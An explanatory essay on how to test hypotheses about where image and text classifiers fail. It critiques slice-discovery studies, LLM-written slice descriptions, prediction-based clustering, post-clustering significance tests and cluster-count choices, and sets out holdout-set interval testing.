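Before writing down a prediction, the investigator should look for evidence against each rule in the discovery set, meaning photographs that fit the rule but that the detector got right. Johnson and colleagues recommend building tools that retrieve such evidence, because most existing tools retrieve the examples most similar to those that support the hypothesis. They expect this to reduce confirmation bias but did not test whether it does. Suppose the detector finds 80 per cent of all rackets. If it also finds 25 of the first 30 indoor rackets, "indoors" looks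 weak and can be dropped. If it finds only 14 of the first 30 rackets without a person, the investigator can keep that rule. Both rules are claims about rates, so a single success does not refute either of them.

The surviving hypothesis might read: "Among photographs of tennis rackets, the miss rate is at least 15 percentage points higher when no part of any person is visible than when some part is." A confidence interval for this difference that is entirely below 15 points on the holdout set would refute it. Anyone who changes the rule after looking at the holdout set has a new hypothesis and needs new data to test it.

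The example resembles one in the tutorial that Johnson and colleagues gave their participants, in which a model is 41.2 per cent accurate on tennis rackets without people and 86.6 per cent accurate on those with people.

### How often people get it right

Johnson and colleagues measured how often people's hypotheses are correct. They trained a ResNet-18 on COCO photographs, kept three quarters of the data for testing, and planted no faults in the model. They chose five kinds of object: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. They assembled 60 slices by taking, for each object, the top four groups from Domino, the top four from PlaneSpot and, as a baseline, four random sets of photographs in which the model had missed the object.

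Fifteen computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning described 12 slices each. Three students described each slice, which gave 180 hypotheses. The students first saw 40 random photographs of the object, then the top 20 in each slice, with the model's errors outlined in red. They did not know which method had produced each slice. For each slice, they wrote one description that covered as many of the photographs as possible, marked the ones that fitted it, and rated how hard the slice was to describe.

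To check a hypothesis, the team used CLIP to rank the test photographs of that object by similarity to the description. Without knowing which method had produced the slice, they looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that met their written rule. They dropped hypotheses with fewer than 15 matching photographs, which left 136. A hypothesis counted as correct if the model's accuracy on the matching photographs was more than 20 points below its accuracy on the 100 photographs closest to a plain prompt such as "a photo of broccoli", which served as a sample of the whole class.

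Of these hypotheses, 70 (51 per cent) were correct. The share was 35 per cent for random errors, 49 per cent for slices from PlaneSpot and 73 per cent for slices from Domino. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant, and it remained so when the team set the threshold anywhere between 10 and 40 points.

Participants found the two algorithms' slices easier to describe than random errors, and their descriptions matched more of the photographs, about 13 of the 20 compared with 9. But the number of matching photographs was almost unrelated to the measured gap (the rank correlation was 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Hypotheses that matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for all hypotheses from the two algorithms.

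People also read the same slice differently. All three participants gave equivalent descriptions for only 25 per cent of the algorithms' 40 slices, and for 30 per cent all three disagreed. All three described one of PlaneSpot's slices as some version of "broccoli on pizza", but they had three unrelated ideas about another. They may have disagreed more than these figures show, because two descriptions counted as different only if neither of two annotators thought they meant the same. Johnson and colleagues suggest using this variety by having a team discuss several candidate hypotheses for each slice. Asking three colleagues to describe a slice independently is an easy way to get the list of features that the procedure needs.

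### How far to trust these percentages

The percentages depend on how the team picked the photographs for checking. CLIP tends to retrieve clear, typical views, which are easier to recognise. The model found the broccoli in 88 per cent of the 100 photographs closest to "a photo of broccoli" but in 58 per cent of all broccoli photographs. The main check therefore compares two sets that CLIP retrieved. The team also tried comparing the matching photographs with the whole class. A third version used the same comparison but a search that favoured photographs CLIP scored as closer to the hypothesis than to the plain class name.

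| Source of the slice | Main check | Compared with whole class | Whole class and changed search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 20% | 48% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Domino | 73% | 53% | 89% |
| All hypotheses | 51% | 37% | 68% |

The order of the three sources is the same in every column, so it is more trustworthy than any single percentage.

Individual verdicts are also noisy. If the model's accuracy is about 70 per cent, the 95 per cent margin of error for a gap is roughly 25 points when measured with 15 matching photographs and about 17 points with 40. Many hypotheses with a true gap near 20 points could therefore have fallen on either side of the threshold. This noise also weakens correlations. With fewer than 90 hypotheses from the two algorithms, the observed correlation of 0.08 rules out a strong link between fit and correctness but is compatible with a true correlation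 of 0.2.

Another problem is that the photographs used for checking came from the same test set as the slices, and Johnson and colleagues do not describe removing the ones participants had already seen. Suppose the model recognises 80 per cent of giraffes, and does no worse on those that fit a certain description. If 10 of the 30 checking photographs are errors from the original slice and the other 20 are new, the model will get about 16 of the 30 right, or 53 per cent. The hypothesis would pass with a gap of 27 points, although there is no real gap. Overlap could therefore have inflated the share of correct hypotheses. It probably does not explain why fit and correctness were not linked, because a description that fitted more of the original photographs could bring more of those errors back into the check.

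The statistical tests also appear to treat the hypotheses as independent, although three came from each slice and up to 12 from each person. This probably makes the differences look more certain than they are. The study covers one small model, five everyday objects and student participants. Johnson and colleagues note that clinicians or content moderators might interpret slices from their own fields differently. A radiologist would know which features of an X-ray are worth listing, but might also be more reluctant to give up prior expectations.

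Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment. *HiBug2* (2025) includes a later user study, in which all four participants preferred the new tool to its predecessor on every criterion. They judged slices of bear photographs partly by whether the attributes matched their expectations of where a model would fail. That criterion favors plausible hypotheses, and the study did not test whether any of them were true.

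### Descriptions written by machines

Language models can write the descriptions instead. Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *LADDER*, do this for image classifiers, one class at a time. Their method first computes how the images the classifier got right differ on average from the ones it got wrong,

Δ = (mean of *z* over correct images) − (mean of *z* over errors)

where *z* is the classifier's own representation of an image, converted into the space of an image-and-text model such as CLIP. The method then retrieves the 100 or 200 sentences closest to Δ from a collection of captions or radiology reports. A language model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, receives these sentences but no images. It returns a list of hypotheses, each with five sentences for testing it. Each image gets a score,

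*s* = *z* · *t*

where *t* is the average embedding of the five sentences. Images with a low score count as lacking the feature, and the method compares the classifier's accuracy with and without it.

On the NIH chest X-rays, this recovered the familiar shortcut of using chest tubes to detect collapsed lungs. The classifier recognised about 98 per cent of collapsed lungs in X-rays that scored as having a chest tube and 31 per cent of the others. All three language models the team tried on these X-rays proposed chest tubes, though the rest of their lists differed.

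However, the hypotheses are worded more strongly than the evidence supports. The prompt instructs the language model to write each one in the form "The classifier is making mistake as it is biased toward <attribute>", which is a causal claim made before any test. An investigator can fix this by rewriting the sentence as a claim about where the errors occur, such as "the classifier misses more collapsed lungs when no tube is visible".

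The lists also mix right and wrong answers. Ghosh and colleagues built a set of bird photographs with one planted shortcut, a yellow box to the left of a red one. The language model proposed five biases. One was the relative position of the two boxes, and the others included small birds and birds on branches. A large gap does not always help to pick the right one. For stethoscopes in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the method proposed these five attributes:

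| Proposed attribute | Accuracy with it | Accuracy without it | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Littmann branding | 95.2% | 51.3% | 43.9 |
| Medical setting | 93.3% | 51.3% | 42.0 |
| Dual-head stethoscope | 95.2% | 53.7% | 41.5 |
| Child with a stethoscope | 93.6% | 58.2% | 35.4 |
| Yellow or copper colour | 87.8% | 55.6% | 32.2 |

A brand name, a hospital room and a child probably don't each matter this much on their own. The scoring may produce part of the gap. It uses the classifier's own representation, and the hypotheses come from sentences chosen for being close to Δ, the direction that separates successes from errors. Images the classifier handles well will therefore tend to score high on these sentences, whatever else they mention. So the score probably depends in part on the model's answer, which makes it a poor rule for deciding which images belong to a group.

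Ghosh and colleagues avoid the problem in an experiment on mammograms by drawing their hypotheses from recorded information about each patient and image. Accuracy on cancer cases differed by 19.5 points between patients aged 70 or over and the rest. Anyone can check a patient's age without using the classifier, so "aged 70 or over" already works as a membership rule.

Somebody also needs to read the output. The ImageNet results list "black ant" as a bias for the class "horizontal bar", with accuracies almost identical to those for the class "ant". This is probably a copying mistake. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on captions, that the pretrained models bring their own biases, and that no person takes part in the discovery stage. They also acknowledge that the later expert review of the proposed biases is subjective.

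*CB-SLICE* (2026) takes its descriptions from a concept bottleneck model, a network that first predicts named concepts and then uses them to reach its answer. This ties the descriptions to something the model computes. The method requires training such a network and supplying the list of concepts, and it does not yet handle incomplete or noisy lists.

Buchmüller, Collaris and colleagues (2026) studied the accuracy of machine-written descriptions more directly in *LangLasso*. Their tool works on tabular data and is not limited to model errors, but the task is the same. A user draws a loop around a cluster on a two-dimensional map, and GPT-5-mini describes how the selected rows differ from the rest. The team compared three inputs to the model: summary statistics for both groups, a 20 per cent sample of the rows, and the full table.

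The model did best when given summary statistics. When given a sample of rows from a bank's marketing data, it reported −1 for a variable whose cluster mean was 0.36. It also missed that customers without a housing loan subscribed more often (57 per cent against 36.6 per cent). It wrote that personal loans were "very common" in a cluster where every customer had one. On customer data, it sometimes added themes that the numbers did not support. The full table was too long for the model on two of the four datasets.

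Statistics did not prevent every mistake. One cluster in a dataset of penguins contained several species, and the model failed to identify this from any of the three inputs. An average can make a mixed group look like a single one, and a language model asked to describe it will still produce a fluent summary. For a failure slice, the safest input is probably a table like the one for tennis rackets, with counts of both errors and successes. A person should still check every number in the reply. Buchmüller and colleagues did not run a user study, so nobody knows how their descriptions affect what people conclude.

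### Putting a hypothesis to an interactive tool

Several participants in the Johnson study wanted to see more of the model's results while writing their descriptions. One asked to retrieve other photographs to check how good the description was. VISLIX, the tool by Yan and colleagues, lets users do this for object detectors. It clusters the detector's false alarms and missed objects, and language models write an explanation for each error and a summary for each cluster. A user can type in a hypothesis, and the tool retrieves errors whose explanations resemble it. A slider controls how close the match must be. For the resulting slice, the tool reports *precision*, the share of detections that are right, and *recall*, the share of real objects that the detector finds.

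Six engineers working on driver assistance and autonomous driving tried the tool. They liked it overall, but two found the explanations superficial, and some explanations were wrong. According to the summary for one group of errors, a dog detector had mistaken towels and pillows for parts of a dog. Yan and colleagues think it more likely that the detector had found only part of each dog or that something blocked the view. Most of the explanations for single images were sound and only mentioned the towels and pillows as being nearby, so GPT-3.5 seems to have introduced the mistake when it combined the explanations. Newer models would probably make fewer such mistakes.

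One engineer noticed snow in some of a car detector's errors and typed "Car in the snow weather". After the engineer adjusted the slider, the slice contained 5 false alarms and 8 missed cars. Precision was 0.38 and recall was 0.27 on the slice, compared with 0.80 and 0.78 over the whole validation set, calculated from the detector's counts. The engineer concluded that snow cover, tree branches and low visibility can affect the detector.

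The comparison is much weaker than it looks. A precision of 0.38 and a recall of 0.27 imply that the slice contained only three correct detections. The text search covers only errors, and the tool adds a correct detection only if it is close to one of those errors in the embedding. A snow-covered car that the detector found easily may be far from all of those errors and so be left out of the slice. The engineer's query quickly turned a hunch into a candidate hypothesis, but testing that hypothesis would require applying one rule, such as "snow lies on the car or the ground", to every car in the set, including those the detector found.

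## How clusters come to be over-read

Slice discovery methods can exaggerate a failure, as the snow query in VISLIX did, and people can read too much into a cluster in several other ways.

### Errors picked from a healthy group

In an example from Plumb and colleagues, a model recognises 90 per cent of the zebras photographed with people, and a slice discovery method returns only the 10 per cent that the model missed. Because the model failed on every photograph in the slice, a reader may conclude that it cannot recognise zebras with people at all.

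Much milder selection can mislead too. Suppose the model's error rate on all images that fit a description is *e*, and the method puts a share *a* of the errors and a share *b* of the correctly recognised images into the slice. The error rate inside the slice is then

*e·a* / (*e·a* + (1 − *e*)·*b*)

If *e* is 10 per cent, *a* is 90 per cent and *b* is 10 per cent, the model gets half of the images in the slice wrong, even though it does well on images of that kind in general.

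The sign of this mistake is that many correctly recognised images fit the membership rule but are not in the slice. An error rate close to 100 per cent is also suspicious, but it doesn't prove that the method selected errors, since a model can fail almost completely on a real slice.

A cluster's high error rate is not evidence that its images have anything in common, because, as Plumb and colleagues point out, a random set of misclassified images has a high error rate too. People asked to describe such a set will still write a description, as the students in the Johnson study did.

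### Groups built from the model's predictions

The problem remains if the clustering leaves out the errors but includes the predictions. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) applied slice discovery to 223,228 chest X-rays from CheXpert Plus, a version of CheXpert with detailed patient records. They trained a classifier to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, on 80 per cent of the images, fitted the clusters on another 10 per cent, and used the last 10 per cent (22,281 images) for testing.

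The clustering method was a simplified version of Domino that used each image's CLIP embedding and the classifier's prediction but left out the true diagnosis. It fitted 15 clusters and then assigned every test image to one.

The classifier's performance varied more across these subgroups than across groups based on the patient records. Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across the 15 discovered subgroups, compared with 0.80 to 0.94 across 17 recorded groups, such as women or patients with fluid in the lungs. *Sensitivity*, the share of enlarged hearts that the classifier finds, ranged from 0.10 to 0.98, compared with 0.39 to 0.60. After correcting for multiple comparisons, accuracy differed significantly from accuracy on the rest of the test set in 11 of the discovered subgroups and 8 of the recorded groups.

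The least accurate subgroup was A5, which the paper describes as "positive preds". Its sensitivity was 0.98, and its *specificity*, the share of normal hearts that the classifier labels normal, was 0.02. These figures follow almost entirely from how the group was formed. If a group contains only X-rays that the classifier labeled enlarged, every enlarged heart in it counts as found and every normal heart as a false alarm, so sensitivity is 1 and specificity is 0 however good the classifier is.

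A5 comes close to this because the clustering used the predictions, probably with extra weight. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the same X-rays, set the weight γ to 10.

A5's accuracy of 0.61 gives no reason to think that it contains an unusual kind of patient. The classifier calls nearly every heart in A5 enlarged, so its accuracy there is roughly the share of A5 patients who have an enlarged heart. The results for the whole test set imply that a positive prediction is right roughly 60 per cent of the time, so A5 is about as accurate as the classifier's positive predictions in general.

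Bissoto and colleagues correctly argue that differences in how common the disease is cannot explain all the gaps, because sensitivity, specificity and AUC do not depend on it. But selecting images by the model's predictions changes all three. AUC was only 0.67 in A5, where a low value is expected because the classifier has to rank X-rays that it scored similarly. Those it scored as clearly normal are in other groups.

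| Subgroup | Description in the paper | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A5 | Positive preds | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| A10 | Positive preds, PA, pacemaker, Pacific Islander | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| A9 | Females, positive preds, support devices | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Whole test set | | 0.47 | 0.94 |
| A11 | Negative preds, unknown | 0.17 | 0.97 |

"PA" means the X-ray beam passed from back to front. The team repeated the clustering with an embedding trained on medical images. Across both runs, 11 subgroups have descriptions that mention predictions. All five with positive predictions have higher sensitivity and lower specificity than the whole test set, and all six with negative predictions have the reverse.

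The 2025 paper contains an even more extreme case. A skin-lesion classifier was right on only 5 per cent of a subgroup with 721 harmless lesions and 17 malignant ones. That means it called at least 680 of the harmless lesions malignant, so the subgroup consists mostly of false alarms.

Descriptions that do not mention predictions can also mislead. Subgroup B14, from the run with the medical embedding, is described as "older patients" and has a sensitivity of 0.17. Bissoto and colleagues suggest that doctors assess such patients themselves instead of relying on the classifier. But among all test patients over 60, sensitivity was 0.45, barely below the overall 0.47. Although older patients are common in B14, most are outside it, and the classifier does much better on those. Bissoto and colleagues make the same suggestion for A0, "high BMI, males", where sensitivity was 0.10. Sensitivity was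 0.48 for all men and 0.47 for patients with a body mass index above 40. The classifier might still do badly on heavy men in particular, but nobody reported that figure.

Seven of the 15 original descriptions include the word "unknown", which is the entire description of A6. A4 and A14 are both described as "support devices, unknown", but A4's sensitivity was 0.39, with a margin of 0.18, and A14's was 0.15. The team recommends that experts examine unexplained groups for properties missing from the records and acknowledges that its analysis does not establish causes.

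The team also noticed many pacemakers in A10 and retrained the classifier to do better on that subgroup. On test images with pacemaker annotations, balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) rose from 70.0 to 73.2 per cent, but there were only 200 such images, so this could be chance. In a more convincing test, the team added two artificial marks to X-rays, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines, so that both were correlated with the disease. The clusters separated all four combinations of the marks. The method can therefore find a strong visual shortcut, but this test doesn't show that A5 is one.

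The clearest warning sign is a description that mentions the prediction, especially when sensitivity and specificity move to opposite extremes. An investigator can cluster again with γ, the weight given to predictions, set to 0 and see how much of the gap remains. In the 2025 paper, the gap between the best and worst subgroups grew as γ increased, but giving predictions more weight would widen the gap even if the method exposed no hidden disparities. The team took the growth as a sign that the method was exposing them, because the subgroups matched recorded attributes about as well as before. On the X-rays, however, the subgroups matched attributes such as age and sex poorly to begin with.

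### Clusters in data that have none

A clustering algorithm set to find two groups will return two, even if the data contain only one. Hivert, Agniel and colleagues (2022), in *Post-clustering difference testing*, drew 200 numbers from a single bell curve, divided them into two clusters and compared the clusters' averages with a t-test. They did this 2,000 times. The p-values, which give the probability of a difference at least that large if there were no real one, were far too small.

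If a clustering algorithm cuts a bell curve in the middle, the averages of the two halves are about 1.6 standard deviations apart. With 100 numbers in each half, the t-statistic is about 19, and anything above 2 usually counts as significant. Collecting more data makes this worse, because the distance between the halves stays the same while the test becomes more sensitive.

Suppose photographs of stop signs vary smoothly from dark to bright, and an algorithm divides them into two clusters. A test will find that one cluster is significantly darker, but only because the algorithm put the boundary there, so the result is no evidence of a separate population of dark photographs. In *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance*, Chen and Gao (2026) simulated cases where an algorithm had cut a single group in two, and a standard test wrongly found a difference between the halves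 in 85 to 100 per cent of them.

Part of the Bissoto study is circular in the same way. The team described each subgroup by testing which attributes were more common in it than elsewhere, and these attributes included the classifier's own scores. Because those scores had helped to form the subgroups, a significant difference in them was almost guaranteed. An association with a recorded attribute such as age is more informative, because recorded attributes were not used directly in the clustering.

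Gao, Bien and Witten (2022) show in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* that finding clusters in one half of the data and testing them in the other does not work for differences in features. They generated pure noise, clustered half of the points, and assigned each point in the other half to a cluster according to its three nearest neighbours in the first half. Testing for a difference using only the second half still produced far too many false positives.

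A difference between clusters found in one half of the data will reappear in the other half if the investigator assigns the new points using the features being tested. Suppose clustering the first half of a set of stop-sign photographs gives a boundary at medium brightness. The investigator then puts the darker photographs from the second half in one cluster and the brighter ones in the other. The second half shows the same difference in brightness as the first, even though none of its photographs helped to choose the boundary.

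Splitting the data does work when the investigator instead tests whether the model's error rate differs inside and outside the cluster. The membership rule comes from the discovery set, and the errors come from the holdout set. Because those errors had no part in choosing the rule or assigning the photographs, the test will give false alarms only at its usual rate if the model errs equally often in both groups.

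Both conditions matter because reusing the old errors would inflate the gap, as with the zebras, and a rule that uses the predictions could produce another A5. The boundary may still run through a continuum. That would undermine a claim that the cluster is a distinct kind of image, but it would not affect a location claim, which needs only a rule and an error rate.

*Selective inference* is a way to test features without splitting the data. An ordinary p-value compares the observed difference with what chance would produce between groups that somebody chose in advance. Gao and colleagues restrict the comparison to datasets in which the algorithm would have returned the same two clusters. In simplified form,

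*p* = P(φ ≥ *d* and φ is in *S*) / P(φ is in *S*)

where *d* is the observed distance between the cluster averages and φ is the distance that chance might have produced if there were no real difference. *S* is the set of distances at which the algorithm still returns these clusters.

To find *S*, one moves the two clusters closer together or further apart, without changing their shapes, and runs the algorithm again. In one of the paper's examples, the observed distance was 4, and the algorithm still returned the same clusters at distances down to 2.8. It no longer found them when their averages coincided. The test therefore compares the distance of 4 only with distances of at least 2.8, so 4 is much less surprising than an ordinary test would suggest.

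This method assumes normally distributed noise and requires knowing how much the features vary and how they are correlated. These quantities are difficult to estimate from the clustered data because real differences between clusters inflate the estimates, which makes the test less able to detect those differences. Chen and Gao avoid the estimation by testing a stricter hypothesis, that every observation in the two clusters has the same underlying mean. They separate the observations into a part that contains their sample covariance and a part whose distribution under this hypothesis does not depend on the true covariance. They then keep the first part fixed, redraw the second many times, and retain only the draws that give the same clusters.

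Slice discovery usually clusters embeddings, so a test must also account for the embedding step. *Selective Inference for Deep Clustering in Latent Spaces* (Mizui, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to clusters found in a neural network's embedding. The network must stay fixed, and its training data must be independent of the data under test. On simulated data with no clusters, an ordinary test exceeded the intended false-positive rate of 5 per cent in every setting, while the new test did not. In tumour samples from low-risk patients, the new test found that 22 of 100 genes differed between two clusters. That number fell sharply with three and four clusters, while the ordinary test kept reporting many differences.

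*Statistical Testing Framework for Clustering Pipelines by Selective Inference* (2026) covers multi-step pipelines. It also points out that splitting the data leaves less for both choosing and testing a hypothesis.

These tests currently have limited use for failure slices. They compare averages of numerical features under assumptions about noise, whereas an investigator usually wants to know something like whether the model errs more on snowy photographs. Writing down a rule for the slice and checking it against new errors is a more direct way to find out. To check whether a cluster is distinct, Hivert and colleagues offer a simpler test of whether a feature's distribution has more than one peak. A single peak suggests that the algorithm has divided a continuum.

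Looking at a plot is less reliable because t-SNE, a popular way to draw high-dimensional data in two dimensions, can show clusters that aren't in the data, though it does preserve well-separated ones. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) gives an example in which the plot shows two conspicuous clusters although the original points are nearly all the same distance apart. In another, a third of the data are outliers, but the plot shows them as part of two neat clusters. The tool that draws PlaneSpot's map uses t-SNE's objective as part of its own, so a gap on that map is worth checking against distances in the original embedding.

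### An arbitrary number of clusters

People who name clusters often treat the number of clusters as a discovery, although it may depend on the algorithm and its settings. Jiang and colleagues argued in a 2025 paper that language models form an "artificial hivemind" whose answers to open-ended requests are too alike. In the paper's best-known example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time. Jiang and colleagues reported that the responses formed two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

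In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 15 newer models and 12 topics. They counted clusters in three ways. They fitted a mixture model and chose the number of clusters by the Bayesian information criterion, used HDBSCAN to find dense regions, and used a spectral method to find weakly connected parts in a network of similar responses. They also applied all three methods to 2,150 responses from the original project, which came from 43 models, a different set from the 25 behind the original figure.

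| Method | New responses, range over 12 topics | Original project's responses about time |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture model | 22–41 | 42–44 |
| HDBSCAN | 6–17 | 5 |
| Spectral method | 4–23 | 4 |

None of these cluster counts is two, but they vary too much for any of them to be the true number of ideas. Some deliberately coarse settings did give very few clusters. The original two-dimensional plot was also a poor guide. In the new data, a plot of this kind captured only 25 to 41 per cent of the variation, and even then about six groups were visible for time.

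Schaeffer and colleagues then examined the content directly, without using embeddings. They had a language model, Claude Fable 5, read the 750 new metaphors about time and record what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the responses, a sculptor in 18.4 per cent, a pickpocket in 16.4 per cent and a weaver in 13.6 per cent. These figures add up to more than 100 because some responses offered several metaphors. In the original project's responses, a river appeared in 90.2 per cent and weaving in 3.3 per cent. The responses therefore have one dominant idea and many rare ones, although a few models that tend to list several metaphors supplied much of the variety.

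Even a careful summary figure can suggest two groups here. The *effective number* of ideas is

exp(−Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*)

where *pᵢ* is the share of idea *i*. Two equally common ideas give exactly 2. The 617 responses that committed to a single metaphor gave 1.86, but a river accounted for 85 per cent of them and no other idea came close. One needs to see the shares to tell these situations apart.

If models could produce only two ideas, developers might have to retrain them. Since rarer ideas already appear, a different prompt might elicit them more often. Schaeffer and colleagues found that five reworded prompts made the responses more varied by most embedding measures, but did not significantly increase the number of distinct ideas.

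They do not dispute that the responses are concentrated, but they found that the original paper exaggerated the similarity by using an easy comparison. It compared responses to the same prompt with responses to unrelated prompts, which had a median similarity of about 0.11. Pairs of responses that expressed different ideas about the same prompt already had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 per cent of them exceeded 0.8, the paper's threshold for convergence. The paper's own pairs exceeded that threshold two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains.

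Failure slices raise the same problem. Bissoto and colleagues used 15 subgroups in every experiment. For several of the methods it compares, *CB-SLICE* picks the number of clusters, from 2 to 20, with the highest silhouette score, which measures how much closer examples are to their own cluster than to the next one. This is less arbitrary, but the search always returns at least two clusters, even if there is only one group. Plumb and colleagues found that two settings of the same method could do almost equally well on average even though one found broad slices and the other found narrow ones.

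One check is to rerun the method with, say, 10, 15 and 25 clusters. If the images behind a hypothesis stay together, the hypothesis does not depend on one particular number of clusters. If they scatter, or if the best description changes each time, the hypothesis probably describes an artifact of the settings.

### Separability taken for reality

Another way to over-read a cluster is to train a classifier to tell its members from other examples, then treat high accuracy as confirmation that the cluster is real. *LLMs Learn Constructions That Humans Do Not Know* (Dunn and Eida, 2025) shows that this check can be badly misleading. A linguistic construction is a grammatical pattern with its own meaning, such as the passive. Researchers often test whether a language model knows a construction by checking whether a classifier can identify it from the model's embeddings.

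Dunn and Eida collected 100 sentences for each of five constructions and computed their embeddings with Pythia 1.4b, a small language model. They then used *k*-means to divide each set into two groups. According to linguists, all the sentences in a set have the same construction, so the distinction between the two groups is invented. They trained a classifier to tell the groups apart and tested it on sentences left out of its training.

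For ordinary sentences with an object, the classifier's F-score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 at best, was 0.94. The scores for all the invented distinctions were between 0.93 and 0.99, while those for the real constructions were between 0.79 and 0.93. For passives with unaltered embeddings, the clustering left all the sentences in a single group, so there was nothing to test.

The two groups of sentences do not differ grammatically. One included "You can change the color of a control" and the other "You change the layout by moving the fields to predefined drop areas." A linguist who had proposed that these were different constructions would have taken the classifier's result as confirmation.

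The high scores are expected. *k*-means assigns each sentence to the nearer of two centres, which puts a flat boundary halfway between them. The classifier also fits a flat boundary in the same embeddings, so it only has to recover the one that *k*-means produced. Testing on held-out sentences does not fix this, because their labels came from the same clustering. The labels for the real constructions came from linguists and did not have to follow any boundary in the embeddings, which probably explains the lower scores.

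Dunn and Eida also conclude that the language model has learned constructions that do not exist for humans. The classifier's score cannot establish this, because a classifier would also easily separate two halves that *k*-means had made from points with no real clusters. Their evidence is much stronger for their first conclusion, that the usual test would confirm a false hypothesis.

In another experiment, GPT-4 received made-up names such as "the Pristine Exemplar construction" and had to pick three matching sentences out of six. It grouped sentences consistently 90 to 95 per cent of the time, whatever the name. This figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, because most pairs of sentences had little opportunity to be grouped inconsistently. With six sentences drawn at random from 100, any given pair appears together about once in 330 prompts, and each reported percentage comes from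 only 100 prompts.

The same mistake is easy to make with a failure slice. If an investigator clusters images by their embeddings and then trains a classifier on those embeddings, high accuracy shows only that the classifier can reproduce the clustering. A better test is to give people the written description and have them sort new images without seeing the cluster labels. If they cannot reproduce the groups, the description does not capture what separates them.

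*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends comparing a finding with what the same method produces when there is nothing to find, for example on a network with random weights or on shuffled labels. For the invented constructions, this would mean repeating the whole procedure with an untrained copy of the language model. If the F-score stayed near 0.94, it would not be evidence of what the trained model had learned. For a failure slice, the investigator can shuffle which images count as errors and rerun the discovery method. If the worst slice in the shuffled data has as large an error gap as the original slice, the original gap is not evidence of a systematic failure.

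## Testing the statement on fresh data

A slice that survives reruns and shuffles is still a hypothesis, because the only evidence for it is the examples that suggested it. Testing it requires a holdout set and a fixed order of steps, so that the results cannot influence the rule.

### From the rule to a verdict

The investigator first freezes the membership rule, including any cut-off. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, chose their cut-offs without looking at any errors. In one of their audits, a question counts as long if it has more words than the median question in the discovery set, and they use the same cut-off for the holdout set. The investigator then applies the rule to the whole holdout set and keeps every example that fits it, including those the model got right.

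Whoever labels these examples, either for whether they fit the rule or for the correct answer, should not see the model's answers. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes an experiment in which 410 crowdworkers labelled texts, some after seeing a language model's suggestions. Those who saw suggestions often adopted them, and scoring the model against their labels raised its F-score on some categories by as much as 0.56. In a failure slice test, such labels would hide the errors that the investigator is trying to count.

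The error gap then needs an interval. If the model's error rate is *e*₁ on the *n* examples that fit the rule and *e*₀ on the *m* others, an approximate 95 per cent interval is

(*e*₁ − *e*₀) ± 1.96 √( *e*₁(1 − *e*₁)/*n* + *e*₀(1 − *e*₀)/*m* )

The earlier hypothesis was that a detector's miss rate on tennis rackets is at least 15 percentage points higher when no part of a person is visible. Suppose that in the holdout set the detector misses 54 of the 120 rackets without a person (45 per cent) and 72 of the 480 with a person (15 per cent). The gap is 30 points, and the interval runs from about 20 to 40, entirely above 15, so the result supports the hypothesis. With a quarter as many photographs and the same miss rates, the interval would run from about 11 to 49. The test would then be inconclusive because the interval includes 15.

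The formula assumes that the examples are independent. Ten frames from one video, or five X-rays of one patient, carry less information than the same number from separate sources. Treating them as independent makes the interval too narrow. The simplest fix is to keep one example per video or patient.

The threshold has to be chosen before the result is known, because it can decide the verdict. In *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) tested whether gaps between groups exceed a tolerance set in advance. They applied their method to COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants in the United States will reoffend. Among defendants whom COMPAS rated high-risk, Black defendants reoffended more often than white ones, and the lower 90 per cent confidence bound on the difference was 2.5 percentage points. This is a violation if the tolerance is 1 point but not if it is 3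 points, so an auditor who chose the tolerance afterwards could report either. The bound is probably too high, because the method assumes negligible error in the white defendants' rate, which is also an estimate.

### Finding every example that fits

A person can sort a few hundred photographs by eye, but a large collection of text is harder to sort. Suppose an investigator suspects that a toxicity classifier wrongly flags harmless comments about Muslims. A search for "muslim" and "islam" misses comments that refer to Muslims in other words. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* reports that, in a set of hotel reviews, searching for "location" found only 6 per cent of the reviews about a hotel's location. A longer list of search terms, written after reading 30 per cent of those reviews, found only 65 per cent.

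The paper's tool, SemSlicer, uses a language model to sort the examples. It turns a phrase such as "Muslim" into a yes-or-no question, which a person can edit. The version that worked best without human help then picks eight varied examples from the data, and a strong model, GPT-4 Turbo, answers the question for each. These answered examples go into a prompt for a smaller and cheaper model, Flan-T5, which answers the question for every example in the dataset. For 6,000 comments, this cost about $1.70 per slice, compared with an estimated $432 for crowdworkers.

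Researchers should try the question on the discovery set before freezing it. One researcher who tried SemSlicer asked for texts about gender and got many that merely contained words like "she". The researcher then realised they were interested in power imbalances between men and women, which needs a different rule.

SemSlicer makes many labelling errors. On 26 slices whose members were already known, its average F-score was 0.72, or 0.76 when a person helped write the question. It did best on artificial hate-speech tests (0.85) and worst on CivilComments, a set of real online comments (0.57). Some apparent errors came from mistakes in the reference labels. The researchers examined 40 comments that SemSlicer had supposedly included by mistake and judged that 24 belonged in the slice. They did not check comments it had left out. The two models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would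 probably do better.

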